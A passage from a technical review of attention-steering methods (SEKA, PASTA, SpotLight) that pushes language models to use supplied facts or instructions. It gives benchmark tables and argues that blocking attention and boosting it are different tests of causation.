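The matrix *P* picks out the part of a key associated with relevance. Li and colleagues learned *P* by comparing the keys of the same text under relevant and irrelevant questions. The number *g* sets the strength of the boost. Unlike a constant bias, this boost depends on which token is attending, because the model multiplies keys by queries.

The table shows how well each model favoured the new fact, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second column comes from putting asterisks around the marked text, and the last from SEKA with a random *P*.

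| Model | No steering | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |

These very large gains show that steering can make a model use a supplied fact. But random directions did nearly as well in most of the models, so the learned directions can't be the main reason. On average, a random *P* still lengthens a key along the key's own direction, which strengthens any existing match with a query. The marked sentence also always gives the right answer in this task. A stricter version would sometimes mark the old fact, or include questions about what used to be true, to test whether the model was using the facts properly or just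 repeating whatever Li and colleagues had marked.

On another task, the models had to name a person's occupation from a biography that stated it near the beginning. SEKA raised accuracy by 11 to 13 points in the two smaller Qwen models but by about 2 points in the Gemma models, which were already around 90%. PASTA lowered Gemma3-4B's accuracy from 89.9% to 82.6%. Using random directions without selecting suitable heads made four of the five models less accurate than they were without steering.

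Steering had mixed effects when one of 30 passages contained the answer. Models often miss answers in the middle of the prompt. When Li and colleagues steered Qwen3 models towards roughly passages 5 to 25, accuracy improved substantially for answers in the middle. Steering towards all 30 mostly helped with answers at the beginning and end, and sometimes made accuracy in the middle worse. PASTA generally did worse than no steering with either range. They chose the range by position, not content, so the test shows that attention affects which positions a model can use, but not that the model had given too little attention to the passage it needed.

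Basu and colleagues also got models to answer from the text rather than from memory by increasing attention to an altered word. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) provides less direct evidence. It reports that steering a model towards selected text as it reasons improved results on every benchmark tested, but its main experiments used SPA, a method that, according to Li and colleagues, adjusts the model's output scores rather than its attention weights.

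Steering attention too strongly can make a model ignore the rest of the prompt. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B's attention towards instructions, not facts. In one example, they told the model to sound sad and asked it to define art. With the SpotLight method at a high setting, the model wrote about being sad and never defined art.

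On general questions, the same model was 62.5% accurate with an instruction alone, and its accuracy did not change when Guardieiro and colleagues added a constant bias towards the instruction. Accuracy was 58.0% with SpotLight and 56.0% with PASTA, but the margin of error was about 7 points, so these apparent losses may be due to chance.

### Why removing attention and adding it are different tests

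Suppose a model answers correctly 42% of the time when it can't attend to a passage and 69% of the time when the passage gets 0.05 or more of its attention. Blocking attention to the passage would lower accuracy by 27 points, but doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 would not raise accuracy. The model relies on this attention, but if the passage normally gets at least 0.05, none of the model's ordinary errors come from too little of it. A blocking experiment compares normal attention with none, so it doesn't show whether the differences in attention that occur in normal use explain errors.

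A small effect from blocking attention is also ambiguous, because another route may compensate for the blocked one or outweigh it. Khan and colleagues trained a version of Laya on shuffled names, which taught it to rely on descriptions. It followed misplaced names only about 11% of the time, so blocking attention to the names could correct little. But when the researchers blocked attention to the descriptions, that version and a similar one followed the names 56% to 58% of the time, which shows that the models still read the names but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

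Experiments that increase attention can also be hard to interpret. A boost may correct an error that had another cause, such as a strong memory of the old fact. A boost may also fail because it disturbed heads that were doing something else. The strength of the boost matters too, because a large one can push attention far beyond any level the model reaches by itself. Guardieiro and colleagues tried multipliers of up to 20, equivalent to a bias of about 3, which are large enough to do this.

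A better test is to measure how much attention is missing and restore only that amount. *Tinted Frames* (2026) did this with models that answer questions about images. The models attended less to the relevant part of an image when a question restricted the form of the answer than when it was open-ended. Restoring that attention to its open-ended level improved accuracy by about 1.3 points on a general reasoning benchmark, while a similar correction for the whole image added only 0.2. Accuracy also rose steadily as attention approached the open-ended level. This is good evidence that the missing attention caused some of the errors, though apparently not many on that benchmark.

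The same approach would work for supplied premises. If a head gives "Anne is in Paris" a share of 0.06 on right answers and 0.04 on wrong ones, the bias that closes the gap is

$$B = \ln\frac{0.06/0.94}{0.04/0.96} \approx 0.43$$

A bias of 2 would instead raise the share from 0.04 to about 0.24, four times its level on right answers. If low attention causes the errors, a bias of 0.43 should correct some of the wrong answers, and a bias of −0.43 should make some of the right ones wrong. Applying the same biases to an irrelevant sentence should have smaller effects, and the model should still answer the Germany question correctly.
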